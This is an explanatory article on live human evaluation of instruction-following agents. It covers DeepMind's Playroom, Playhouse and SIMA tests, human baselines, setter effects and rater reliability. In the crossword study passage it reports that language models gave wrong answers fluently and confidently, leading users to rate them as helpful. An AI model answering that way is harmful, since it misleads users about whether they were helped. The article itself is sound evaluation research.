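# Live human evaluation of instruction-following agents and its comparison with human performance

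## What a live evaluation measures and why it is used

In a live evaluation, a person gives an artificial agent instructions in real time, and someone judges whether the agent followed them. The agent may be a simulated or physical robot, or software that operates a computer. Researchers usually also have people do the agent's task and compare their success rate with the agent's. Much of the published work on the method comes from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), whose researchers began in 2020 with agents in a simulated room of toys and furniture.

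*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, 2020) includes a typical exchange between two players in a room. The first player receives the cue "Ask the other player to position something relative to something else", looks around, and types "take the white robot and place it on the bed." The second player finds the toy robot, picks it up and puts it on the bed. Someone then has to decide whether this was a success. In this example the same trained agent played both parts, but in a live evaluation a person gives the instruction and the agent carries it out.

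The player who gives instructions or asks questions is the setter, and the player who carries them out or answers is the solver. An episode is a continuous stretch of play between them. In the 2020 tests, an episode lasted at most two minutes and usually contained one instruction. From 2021, it lasted five minutes and contained three or four. A success rate is the share of attempts that a judge accepts. An attempt can be an episode or a single instruction, so the reader has to know which is being counted. The judge may be the setter or a rater, who watches the recording afterwards and took no part in the session.

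The human baseline is the success rate of people who do the solver's job in the same test. Dividing by it gives the normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's success rate}}{\text{human baseline}}$$

If an agent succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and people in 80 of 100 (invented figures), the normalised score would be 0.75. Dividing by the human rate helps account for factors other than the agent that affect its raw success rate, such as how hard the setters' requests are, how awkward the controls are and how strict the judge is. Human solvers face the same obstacles, so their score gives an idea of how much success was possible. This works only if people and agents get the same tasks, interface, time limits, information and judging.

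The idea goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine takes a human player's part and an interrogator questions it. Live evaluation keeps the live questioner and also puts a machine in a person's place, but its judge decides whether the task was done, whereas Turing's interrogator had to work out which player was which.

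### The Playroom and the Playhouse

DeepMind's first simulated room was called the Playroom, and the software generates a new version of it for every episode. Each room is L-shaped, with its two longest walls measuring between 6 and 10 metres, and contains two to four pieces of furniture and four to twelve small objects lying on the floor or on the furniture. The objects come in 23 kinds, including rubber ducks, hairdryers and toy trains, and in ten colours. Because the room changes each time, an agent cannot memorise where the furniture stands, and because of the L shape it often cannot see the thing it needs from where it starts. The two players each steer a robot avatar that can walk, look around, and grab or drop things, and they talk through a typed chat. The agent uses much the same controls, sees the room as an image of 96 by 72 pixels, and chooses 15 actions a second.

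The setter's cue specifies only the type of request, sometimes with a modifier such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter then explores the room and makes up the instruction, so the researchers control the mix of skills in the test without writing the instructions.

The 2020 team first recorded 610,608 episodes of pairs of people playing this game. They then trained agents on the recordings, chiefly by behavioural cloning, which means training an agent to predict the actions that people took. To test an agent, they had it play the solver. Getting a human baseline required almost no extra work, since the recordings already showed people in that role.

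In 2021 the team moved to the Playhouse, a set of adjoining rooms such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) describes requests there that range from putting a book on a blue bookshelf to "Bring food to the table so that we can eat". One setter asked the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball would roll near a clock.

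### Why a program often cannot decide success

Chess and StarCraft have rules that determine who won. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) wrote in a blog post, also called *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, that their interactions have no notion of winning or losing, and that it is unclear exactly what "near" means when a setter wants one thing near another. A program needs definitions, and the team wrote them for a few simple tests. "Near" meant within 1 metre, a "lift" meant raising the object higher than 1 metre, and an answer about colour was right if it appeared on a list of allowed words.

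All of these give wrong results in some cases. The test for putting one object near another gives a point as soon as the two are within a metre of each other, so a solver who carried the object past the target on the way to somewhere else would pass. A solver who set it down 1.1 metres away would fail, though many people would be satisfied. Changing the distance does not always fix this. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box", where the closest place is inside the box but the speaker probably wants the ball beside it.

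Programmed tests of colour and lifting are also hard to score. An agent that looks at a blue object may answer "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", and Abramson and colleagues (2021) attributed low scores on their colour test partly to answers missing from their list. They also asked how high an agent should lift an object, and what should happen if the object is a table. When they corrected the program that scored counting questions, the measured score changed by up to 30%, although the agent was the same. Human scores are affected too. In 2020 the team had people play the programmed tests without telling them how they were doing. The players scored well but not perfectly, partly because their judgement of when a task was finished did not always match the program's criteria.

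Better programming would probably fix this for any single request. A longer list of colours is easy to write, and the height of a lift could depend on the object. But the 2020 recordings contain 320,144 different setter utterances and the 2021 recordings contain 778,808 different instructions, so a check written for one will rarely fit another. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) works through a request to set a cup down "near you". A program that scored it would have to handle the many ways of phrasing and fulfilling the request, ignore the colour of the cup, and still decide what counts as "near".

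Sometimes the software has no record of the goal. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024), which tested agents in commercial video games, gives the instruction "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". No game has a variable for that, and researchers generally cannot read the internal state of commercial games anyway.

Some requests have more than one right answer. In one Playroom episode between two people, the setter asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table", apparently thinking of a red toy aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table, and the researchers counted it as a success. A program that had stored the setter's intended object would have marked it as a failure. A person who can see the room notices both readings and can accept either.

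*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* treats success as subjective and has people judge it. Judges know what people usually mean by words like "near", and they can apply that knowledge to requests that nobody foresaw. Such words are still vague, so two judges can disagree about whether a robot is near a bed.

### Four kinds of measurement

The cheapest measurement involves no session. Researchers hold back some recordings of people, show the agent what the person saw at each step, and check how much probability it gave to the action that the person took. For behavioural cloning the result is a prediction loss:

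$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here $B$ is the number of recordings in a batch, $a_{n,t}$ is the person's action at step $t$ of recording $n$, $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything observed up to then, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the agent, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that action. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss is flawed because it weights every step equally. As DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) point out in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, idling for an instant counts as much as grasping an object, though the grasp may happen only once and decide the whole interaction. Idling is also very common, with an average proportion of 0.69 in the Playhouse recordings. In addition, the agent never acts during this test. In real play, a wrong action changes what the agent sees next and can take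 it into situations that no recording covers.

In a scripted probe task, the agent acts on a pre-written instruction, and a program decides success by rules like the 1-metre ones above. The 2020 team made six such tasks: going somewhere, lifting, positioning, naming a colour, saying whether something exists in the room, and counting. In the lifting task, an instruction appears after a random delay of up to ten seconds, the agent has two minutes, and picking up the wrong kind of object ends the episode with a score of zero. The team typically ran 1,000 episodes of each task without human observers. The results are easy to interpret because each task tests a named skill. But these six skills are a small part of what setters ask for, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* warns that one could build an agent that scores highly on moving objects but cannot speak.

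Video rating brings back human judgement. Raters watch recordings of the agent, skipping backwards and forwards as they like, and mark each episode as a success or a failure. To produce the recordings, the 2020 team replayed a human setter's words and movements from an old episode and let the agent respond as solver, so the requests are ones that people really made. However, the replayed setter cannot react to the solver. It doesn't answer questions or wait to receive an object, and it sometimes disturbs things the solver needs. The team therefore left out requests to hand something over and requests to do two things in a row.

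In live evaluation, which DeepMind's papers call interactive evaluation, a human setter interacts with the agent in real time. The setter makes up each request on the spot and can base it on what the agent has just done. The setter can also answer the agent's clarifying questions, which other evaluation methods don't allow. Only the setter's part has to be live. In 2020 raters judged recordings of the sessions afterwards, while in 2021 the setters judged the agent themselves. The test measures how well the agent handles ordinary, cooperative use. The 2021 setters did not look for failures or try to provoke bad behaviour, so a high success rate is evidence about everyday requests but very weak evidence about how the agent would respond to someone hostile. The method is also slow, since a person can test only one agent at a time and no faster than real time, and no two sessions contain the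 same requests. DeepMind's researchers still treated it as the "gold standard" against which they checked faster measurements.

### From the Playroom to SIMA 2

The 2020 agent learned in the Playroom from recordings of people, with extra rewards from a model trained to tell human play from agent play. MIA, the Multimodal Interactive Agent, followed in 2021 and worked in the Playhouse. In May 2022 the team published the Standardised Test Suite (STS), a form of video rating in which a recorded situation replays up to a chosen moment, the agent takes over, and people rate the result. That November they reported an agent trained further on human feedback. People had marked moments of progress and error in recordings. The team trained a model to predict these marks, then trained the agent to score well with that model. Human setters then tested the agent in live sessions. In 2024, SIMA, the Scalable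 Instructable Multiworld Agent, took instruction-following into commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes its successor, which runs on Google's Gemini model and can converse while it plays.

The two SIMA projects only partly belong to this history, because they adopt the Playroom's comparison with humans more than its live sessions. Their tests mostly use preset tasks, each consisting of a saved game and a written instruction. A program decides success if it can read the game's state or detect a message on the screen. Otherwise people, typically five per video, judge a recording of the attempt. In 2024, each judge had played the game for at least 16 hours. For SIMA 2, the team also recorded people attempting the full set of tasks under conditions designed to be close to the agent's, including its time limits.

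SIMA 2 retains some parts of the live session. Pairs of setters and solvers still produce part of its training data, and in some of its tests the agent gets its next instruction only after finishing the last one, as it might with a person present. But the instructions are fixed in advance, and a program checks whether the agent has completed them. SIMA 2 can also ask what a user meant by an ambiguous request, which is the sort of behaviour a live setter would prompt, but the SIMA Team give only examples of this and no success rate.

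## How a live session is run

In the Playhouse, a live session lasts five minutes. The setter plays with a keyboard and mouse. In DeepMind's interface for the earlier Playroom, the setter's screen shows the avatar's view, the prompt, a meter with the remaining time, the chat so far and a box for typing. The solver's screen is the same except that it doesn't show the prompt.

At the start, the setter either receives a prompt or may ask for anything. One prompt in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reads "Ask the other player a question about the existence of an object". The setter walks through the rooms, because a good request depends on what is in them, and then makes a specific request, such as asking whether there is a blue duck in any room without furniture. The solver has to search the house and type an answer. The setter watches and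 can reply if the solver asks something. Once the setter decides the attempt is over, they record whether it succeeded and go on to the next request, until time runs out.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team put each agent through about 2,200 such episodes on average, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. At about 3.5 instructions per episode, that makes roughly 7,700 verdicts per agent. Pairs of people averaged slightly more, at 3.98 instructions in the same five minutes. The team do not explain the gap, but slow agents would produce one, since the clock keeps running while the setter waits. In the 2020 recordings of two people playing, the setter took 26 seconds on average to come up with a task and the solver took 28 seconds to do it. If sessions with agents are similar, setters spend about half of the time coming up with tasks.

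The 2020 Playroom sessions were simpler. The setter gave one instruction and ended the episode after deciding that the agent had succeeded or had certainly failed. Raters later judged recordings of 27,895 episodes across four agents, or about 7,000 per agent.

With one instruction per episode, every attempt starts in a fresh room, so a failure cannot affect the next attempt. In a five-minute session, an agent that knocks a plant off a table may have to deal with the fallen plant two instructions later. But the longer session is closer to how people would use a household robot, because the setter can build on what has just happened. The versions also differ in who judges, which affects how reliable the verdicts are. A setter knows what they meant by the request, while a rater can replay the recording and has no stake in the conversation.

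In both versions, the setter's patience affects the score. If a setter gives up after 40 seconds on an agent that would have found the duck after 50, the attempt counts as a failure. A rater cannot correct this later because the recording ends when the setter stops it.

The 2020 agent could also give instructions, but the team saw little reason to test that role live. In all but one of their tasks, a setter's success depends only on the prompt, what the setter saw, and the first message they typed, so raters can judge it from a recording with no solver present.

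### Prompts and free choice

By 2022, the team's list for sessions with agents contained 15 prompts for instructions and 10 for questions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints the full list. Some prompts are narrow, such as asking the other player to lift or count something. Others call for two actions in a row, or for pushing one object around with another, and one allows "an activity of your choice". There are also ten modifiers, which change the wording. One requires words such as "not" and "isn't", and another forbids the words "bed", "door" and "window", so the setter has to describe those things another way.

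The team had three worries about leaving everything to the players. People who already know how to use a simulated house tend to skip simple requests, so basic skills such as naming an object would rarely come up. Players might also settle into a few favourite requests, or bring in undesirable biases. A fixed script for every interaction, however, would require the researchers to foresee everything that people might want. Prompts are a compromise between free choice and a script. The team gave these reasons for how they collected training data, but they also apply to the live tests, which closely copied that process.

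The mix of requests can greatly change a test's result. The team tested a version of MIA that received no images. When people rated recordings of it, it did reasonably well on questions, probably because many have only a few possible answers and it could guess, but it failed almost completely at following instructions. If setters had been free to ask mainly yes/no questions, the agent would have looked much more capable than it was.

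When requests are based on prompts, the score reflects the researchers' mix of requests, which may differ from what people would ask for at home. Free-form requests reduce this problem but do not remove it. DeepMind told its free-form setters to use their best judgement to keep their requests similar to the prompted ones, and the team monitored the requests for ethical concerns.

### Cooperative and adversarial setters

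The team call the setters who tested MIA in 2021 "not adversarial", but do not say whether they told them to behave this way.

In 2022 the team also ran sessions in which they told setters to give the agent requests it would probably struggle with. They used 162 situations from these sessions in a harder version of the Standardised Test Suite, their test that uses recorded situations.

This harder test showed a difference that ordinary live sessions had missed. The team had trained two agents with human feedback. One practised on replays of human setters, and the other practised with a second agent that had learned to imitate setters. Live setters gave the two similar scores, but the agent that had practised with an artificial setter did clearly worse on the 162 hard situations. The hard test also differed from the live sessions in using recordings, so the team ran both agents on its original,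 easier set of recorded situations. The two tied again, which suggests that the harder requests caused the difference.

If every setter tried to break the agent, the score would depend on how good the setters are at finding weaknesses, and it would be a poor measure of normal use. It would also be less useful for comparing the agent with people. A setter who has noticed that the agent cannot stack objects may keep asking for towers. Human solvers would find most of those towers easy, so the gap between people and the agent would look larger than it is across ordinary requests. Running adversarial sessions separately from ordinary ones, as DeepMind did, gives a separate score for each.

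The team could also find weak spots without hostile setters. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent's view, took control when the agent was clearly failing, finished the task, and handed control back. These sessions were mainly a source of training data, since they show how to recover from a mistake. But the recordings also mark each moment when the person stepped in, and the team could use those marks to find situations for later tests.

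### Who the setters are and what they know

The 2020 participants were contractors from Google's internal labelling platform, who signed consent forms and received a fixed hourly rate. Such contractors are convenient for long experiments because they learn the controls, can return for many sessions, and have no reason to rush when paid by the hour. They are also unusual users, since someone who has typed hundreds of instructions to a simulated robot probably phrases them more clearly than a newcomer would, and has no real need for the robot to carry them out.

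Setters may also behave differently if they know that the other player is an agent. When the team recorded pairs of people in 2020, they did not tell participants who their partner was, and they seated setters and solvers apart so that they could not see each other's screens or talk outside the game. They describe no such concealment for the sessions with agents. Some setters must have known, because they were instructed to challenge the agent. Another 2022 experiment used the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower", whereas the standard prompts say "the other player". The team does not report whether setters knew in the ordinary live tests.

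An older experiment with telephone software shows how much the choice of participants can matter. An automated service called Let's Go had answered evening calls about bus times in Pittsburgh since 2005. In 2010, four research teams, including the Let's Go team, each supplied a system for the same job. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) compared how these systems did with two groups of callers.

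The first callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world. A web page gave each of them eight scenarios, such as getting from a certain street corner to the airport by 10:45, and they called each system twice. The scenarios used pictures more than words, to avoid suggesting what callers should say. One system had connection problems and poor results, and the organisers dropped it. In July and August they connected the other three to real passengers. People then went through the logs of both tests by hand and counted a call as complete if the system gave a correct answer. The table also shows each system's errors in recognising callers' words, as a percentage.

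| System | Calls completed: researchers | Calls completed: passengers | Word errors: researchers | Word errors: passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 was clearly the best with researchers, but System 4 did better than it with passengers. In both tests the gap between them is about two and a half times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues traced much of the reversal to speech recognition. System 4 collected one piece of information at a time, which probably led passengers to give short answers that it could recognise. Researchers may have needed less guidance, so System 3's looser design did not hinder them. Passengers also had shorter calls and used fewer words per turn with all three systems, and may have been less patient.

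Researchers mostly called from quieter places than passengers did, they asked about invented journeys, and few of them knew Pittsburgh. The organisers also counted every call without an answer as a failure, even though a passenger might have hung up because the bus had arrived. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of recruitment, but it does show that a ranking from one group in one setting may not hold in another. This matters for DeepMind's results because contractors with prompts are more like the researchers than like the passengers.

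Researchers can test a system on people who resemble its real users without releasing it to the public. *Dialogos*, a report on an Italian telephone system for planning journeys, describes a trial with 493 people whose home regions matched those of the phone company's customers. They called from homes, telephone boxes, streets and stations. On the first call each person followed a set route, and on the third they chose their own. The researchers could therefore observe the same person on a controlled task and a free one, though the free call always came last, when callers had had some practice.

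### Keeping up with a person

The software normally shows the agent an image and waits for its action before moving the simulation forward, so a slow agent just takes longer to test. This stops working once a person is in the same simulated room, because the person's avatar would freeze each time the software waited.

DeepMind wanted its agents to run at 30 steps a second, but they slowed as they grew, and many ran at about half of real time. The largest, MIA\*\*, had 165 million parameters, about three times as many as the standard MIA. It was too slow for live sessions, so the team could test it only on recorded situations, where speed does not matter. Larger agents generally scored better, which meant the team could not run the gold-standard test on its best agent. The team chose to build better agents first and make them faster later. That is reasonable for research, but it left open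 how well MIA\*\* would have done with a person.

Slowness can also lower the scores of agents that do take part. An agent at half speed needs about twice as long to cross a room, and the setter may give up on it. Speed is arguably part of what a live test should measure, because a person who asks a robot for a cup cares when the cup arrives, though one could call it unfair to penalize an agent that made all the right choices. It helps to report how long successful attempts took alongside the success rate, as the team did in 2022.

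MIA takes in a new image only 3.75 times a second and produces eight sets of movements for each one. This reduces computing because the large parts of the network do not have to run for every movement, but MIA cannot react to anything that happens between two images, a gap of about a quarter of a second.

Delay is a separate problem from speed. An agent may produce enough actions per second and still have each one arrive late, because the image has to travel over a network, and the agent then has to compute a response and send it back. The commercial games in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* keep running meanwhile. If the agent sees a gap in the ground and chooses to jump, its character may have walked into the gap before the key press arrives.

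The SIMA Team dealt with this in training. Instead of the action that a person took at the moment of the image, as in ordinary behavioural cloning, SIMA learned to predict the action that the person took slightly later. If the delay is $d$ steps, the agent learns

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t+d} \mid o_{\le t})$$

where $a_{t+d}$ is the person's action $d$ steps after the latest observation. During testing, the team held images and actions in a buffer so that the timing matched the training. An action that takes $d$ steps to arrive is then the right one for the moment of its arrival. The team also shortened the delay itself, for example by keeping the network's memory on the chip between steps.

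This works for things the agent can see coming, such as the gap, but not for surprises. If a person suddenly types "stop", the agent can't predict it from the earlier images, so it will still respond $d$ steps late. Most of SIMA's tests used instructions fixed in advance, so such interruptions were rare, but they are common when a live setter is present.

### How setters change the test

DeepMind's researchers found that setters tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. They describe the shift as subtle and give no figure for its size, but even a moderate shift can hide a real difference in ability between agents.

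Suppose that half of the requests are easy and half are hard (all figures here are invented). A strong agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 70%. A weaker agent succeeds on 80% and 30%, so on the same mix it would score 55%. But the setters see it struggling and make 80% of their requests easy. Its score becomes

$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 70\%$$

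and the two agents appear equal. The same thing can happen in the comparison with people. If setters save their hardest requests for human solvers, the human baseline falls and the agent's normalised score rises, although the agent has not improved.

Some adjustment by the setter helps the agent and belongs in the test. In 2020, the best agent succeeded in 59.0% of live episodes and 57.0% of episodes in which the team replayed a recorded setter. The team suggests that a live setter may, for example, step out of the agent's way. People also do this for each other, and an agent in a real home would benefit from it. But researchers cannot easily tell whether a setter is cooperating in this way or has stopped asking for anything hard.

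Setters also differ in their habits and change over time, as they get better at the controls, tire of some requests and discover new ones. If setters test one agent in January and its successor in June, part of the difference in the agents' scores may come from the setters.

The simplest precaution is to fix how often each prompt comes up. In the 2020 recordings, the software drew the prompt at random, so a setter could not avoid a type of request because the solver was bad at it. This controls the type of request but not its difficulty. A setter with the prompt "Ask the other player to lift something" can still choose between a ball at the agent's feet and the smaller of two boats behind a sofa. Researchers can correct for changes in the mix of types afterwards by reweighting the scores, but they can correct for difficulty within a type only if someone has rated it.

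Randomly assigning partners reduces the effect of differences between setters. To record pairs of people, the 2020 team split the participants randomly into two groups and drew one player from each group for every pair. The two players swapped roles every half hour, and the team reshuffled the pairs every hour, so each person played with several partners. The team describe this scheme only for sessions between people, but it would also work with agents in place of some partners, and would keep one agent from getting all the generous setters.

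Testing the agents in alternation guards against drift over time. In Pittsburgh, each of the three systems answered calls for two days at a time until it had covered 14 days. This schedule gave all three the same share of weekdays and weekends, and anyone who called twice in one day reached the same system. DeepMind's setters, unlike public callers, did not need a consistent service, so researchers working with such setters could switch agents after every episode. If a new agent arrives months after the old one was tested, the old agent has to be tested again alongside it, which adds to the cost.

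Alternation works best if the setter does not know which agent is next. A setter who remembers that an agent is bad at counting then cannot plan an easy request for it. But hiding the agent's identity becomes less effective as the session goes on. An agent reveals its identity when it stands still for ten seconds or answers "three beds" to a question about a ball, and with three or four instructions in a session, the setter has time to adjust.

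Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing agents only on the first instruction of each session. If software assigns the agents at random and hides which one is playing, and the agent does nothing until it receives an instruction, the setter knows nothing about the agent when choosing the first instruction, so any difference in those instructions is due to chance. This comparison would leave out more than two thirds of the verdicts, but researchers could still use the later instructions to see how far setters had adapted.

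## Who judges success and how reliable the verdicts are

In DeepMind's live sessions, raters judged success in 2020 and setters did in 2021. Even a careful setter and a careful rater can disagree about the same attempt, because they have different information.

Setters can judge whether the solver did what they wanted, but raters have only the wording of the instruction to go on. The setter who apparently wanted the toy aeroplane next to the magenta table, for example, might well have called the keyboard a failure, although the researchers counted it as a success. A household robot's owner cares more about getting what they wanted, but it seems unfair to mark a robot down for a vague request.

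*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes an interface that showed raters the solver's camera view and both players' messages. Raters could rewind to check, for example, whether a ball had touched a box, while the setter would have seen this only once, perhaps from across the room. But raters did not see the setter's prompt or view, so they had to guess from the setter's message what the setter was looking at.

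The team also chose which part of each recording the raters saw. A clip began with the setter's first message and lasted at most 60 seconds, because more than 95% of human episodes ended within that time. If the solver typed something, the clip stopped five seconds later, and only the first answer counted. A solver who typed "two" and then corrected it to "three" would fail, although a setter might have accepted the correction. An agent that needed 70 seconds would also fail.

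At first the team asked raters to draw a curve showing how well the solver was doing at each moment. This was slow, and the curves were inconsistent between raters, so the team switched to asking only whether the solver had succeeded or failed.

### When participants misjudge success

Users can misjudge how well a system worked. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared users' opinions of four language models with measured results, using 1,015 recorded sessions across five tasks. In one task, 350 paid participants each worked on a crossword for about half an hour with one of the models as a chat partner. They then rated the model from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the correct letters.

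| Model | Letters correct | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 63% | 3.14 | 3.65 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Davinci | 55% | 1.92 | 2.26 |
| TextBabbage | 47% | 2.27 | 3.14 |

TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage had extra training in following instructions. TextBabbage's users got the fewest letters right, yet they rated it about as helpful as Jumbo and more helpful than Davinci. Chance could explain much of the small accuracy gaps among the lower three models, so these averages are weak evidence. The evidence is clearer for one of the five puzzles, where people using TextDavinci were significantly more likely than users of the other models to find their model helpful, but significantly less likely to fill in the right letters. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models gave wrong answers fluently and confidently, and that users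 mistook this for help.

A setter in the Playhouse is less likely to misjudge the solver's success on an instruction than on a question, because they can watch the solver carry out the instruction, such as putting a book on a shelf. If the setter asks how many beds there are without having counted them, they may accept a confident "three" even if it is wrong. A rater may do no better, because the recording shows only the rooms that the solver visited.

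Users of early speech systems made similar mistakes. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* describes a 1996 test in which 16 people planned routes by talking or typing to a computer. Seven of them failed to reach a task's goals. In three of those attempts, the person had misunderstood what the system did and ended the conversation believing they had succeeded.

Sometimes a user reports success where a program records failure, and both verdicts are reasonable. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a University of Cambridge study of a telephone service that recommended restaurants. The researchers gave paid users a task and then asked them whether they had found everything they were looking for. A program also checked whether the system had supplied everything in the task. In one example, the user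 had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user asked only for the phone number, got it, and reported success. The program recorded a failure because the system had never given the address, which was part of the task.

DeepMind's 2020 procedure avoids this conflict, since the raters compared the solver's actions with the setter's message and never saw the prompt. The conflict was common in Cambridge. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, estimate that it happened in at least 20% of conversations. To train one version of their system, they kept only the conversations in which the user and the program agreed. They needed about 850 conversations to get 500 usable ones, so they discarded 41%. In the 2016 experiment, the same filter required about 700, and they discarded 29%. They also found that some users answered carelessly.

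Discarding disputed attempts would distort an evaluation, though it may be tolerable when collecting training data. Suppose a setter and a rater judge the same 100 attempts. They both accept 60, both reject 20, and disagree about the other 20. The success rate among the undisputed attempts is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the disputed attempts count, the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how they are judged. The disputed attempts are also probably the near misses, which are the most informative about how good the agent is.

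Leaving out difficult users can also raise the measured success rate substantially. *Dialogos* reports that the success rate in the Italian telephone trial rose from 71.7% to 84.5% when the researchers removed conversations with uncooperative callers. If researchers removed such sessions for the agent but kept them for people, the comparison would favour the agent.

### How often raters agree

In 2020 DeepMind's team had several raters judge some of the same episodes. They treated the majority verdict as correct, counted ties as failures, and measured how often individual verdicts matched the majority. The main text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives 87.56% for human solvers and 91.88% for human setters. A table in the appendix swaps the two figures, so it is safest to say that about nine in ten verdicts matched for either role.

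Matching the majority is easier than being right, because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority. Suppose that three raters judge every episode, that each is right with probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. One rater disagrees with the other two with probability $3p(1-p)$, and when this happens a third of the votes fail to match. The expected match rate is therefore

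$$1 - p(1-p)$$

Three raters who tossed coins would each match the majority 75% of the time. A match rate of 87.56% corresponds to raters who are wrong about 15% of the time, slightly more than the 12% of the time they disagree with the majority. Raters can also agree and all be wrong if they share a mistaken idea of what "near" means.

The team's other measure is balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

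$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of successes marked as successes} + \text{share of failures marked as failures}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy matters when one verdict is much more common than the other. Raters accepted 93.27% of the human instruction-following episodes. Someone who marked every one of these a success without watching would have 93.27% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

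An agent that received no images succeeded as solver in only about 2% of episodes. Raters matched the majority verdict on 98.22% of its episodes, but their balanced accuracy was 84.33%. Nearly all of the agreement came from obvious failures, and the raters were less reliable on the few episodes that might have been successes. Across all the human and agent solvers in the 2020 work, balanced accuracy ranged from about 84% to 90%.

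These figures still treat the majority as correct. For the Standardised Test Suite in 2022, the team randomly mixed reference episodes with known labels into the raters' ordinary work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on these episodes. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a majority, although someone still had to decide the right labels. The team also used the reference episodes to check that rating quality did not decline over time.

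### Correcting agreement for chance

If two raters judge the same episodes and neither is the authority, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of episodes on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own proportion of successes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

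Suppose that two raters watch 100 episodes of people playing (the figures here are invented). Both accept 89 and both reject 3. They disagree on the remaining 8, with each rater accepting four that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of episodes, which sounds good. But each of them accepted 93 episodes, so by chance they would agree on $0.93^2 + 0.07^2$, or about 87%. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.39$$

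The same two raters then watch 100 episodes of an agent. They agree on accepting 56 and rejecting 36, and again disagree on 8. Agreement is still 92%, but each rater accepts only 60 episodes, so chance agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, and kappa is 0.83.

The difference comes from the failures. At least one rater saw a failure in 11 of the human episodes, and both did in 3 of those. At least one rater saw a failure in 44 of the agent's episodes, and both did in 36. The raters are much less consistent about which human episodes were failures, even though their raw agreement is the same for humans and the agent.

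Kappa tends to fall when one verdict is rare, even if the raters work just as well, so a low kappa does not prove that they were careless. Kappa is more useful alongside the full counts, which show whether the disagreements concern successes or failures.

### An audit of 100 failures

Statistics like these show how often raters disagree but not why. In 2022 DeepMind's team looked into the reasons by having people attempt the recorded situations in the Standardised Test Suite and examining a random sample of 100 attempts that raters had marked as failures. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* attributes 59 of these failures to the players and 41 to the raters.

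| Source | Reason | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was imprecise | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater | Was strict about what counted as done | 15 |
| Rater | Faced an ambiguous case | 15 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

For example, the imprecise players did not turn an object far enough, or balanced one object on another so badly that it fell off. Some deadlines were so tight that a player who did not start immediately could not find the object and finish the task.

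Strict raters rejected attempts for reasons the setter might not have cared about. Some failed a solver for typing an unnecessary message in the chat. Others rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides. Most ambiguous cases involved colours, especially shades of pink and off-white, or the number of objects when some were hard to see.

The share of failures attributed to raters is large enough to affect the human success rate. People succeeded in about 73% of attempts on this test, so raters rejected 27%. If 41% of those rejections were really successes, the true rate would be about 84%. If only the 11 plain rating mistakes are counted, it would be about 76%. The true rate is probably in between, since some of the ambiguous attempts may deserve to fail. The sample of 100 is also small, so the raters' true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or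 lower.

The audit covered only attempts that raters had rejected, so it could not detect failures they had wrongly accepted. Correcting those errors would lower the human score. A full audit would also sample accepted attempts.

Adding more raters would help with some of these problems. If each rater is independently right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time, and the majority of five about 99%. A majority vote should catch most of the 11 plain mistakes, since a second rater is unlikely to make the same slip. It would do less for the other 30, where clearer instructions would help more. If most people think a row of plants should stand upright, five raters will reject one that doesn't as readily as a single rater would.

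### Strict and lenient rules

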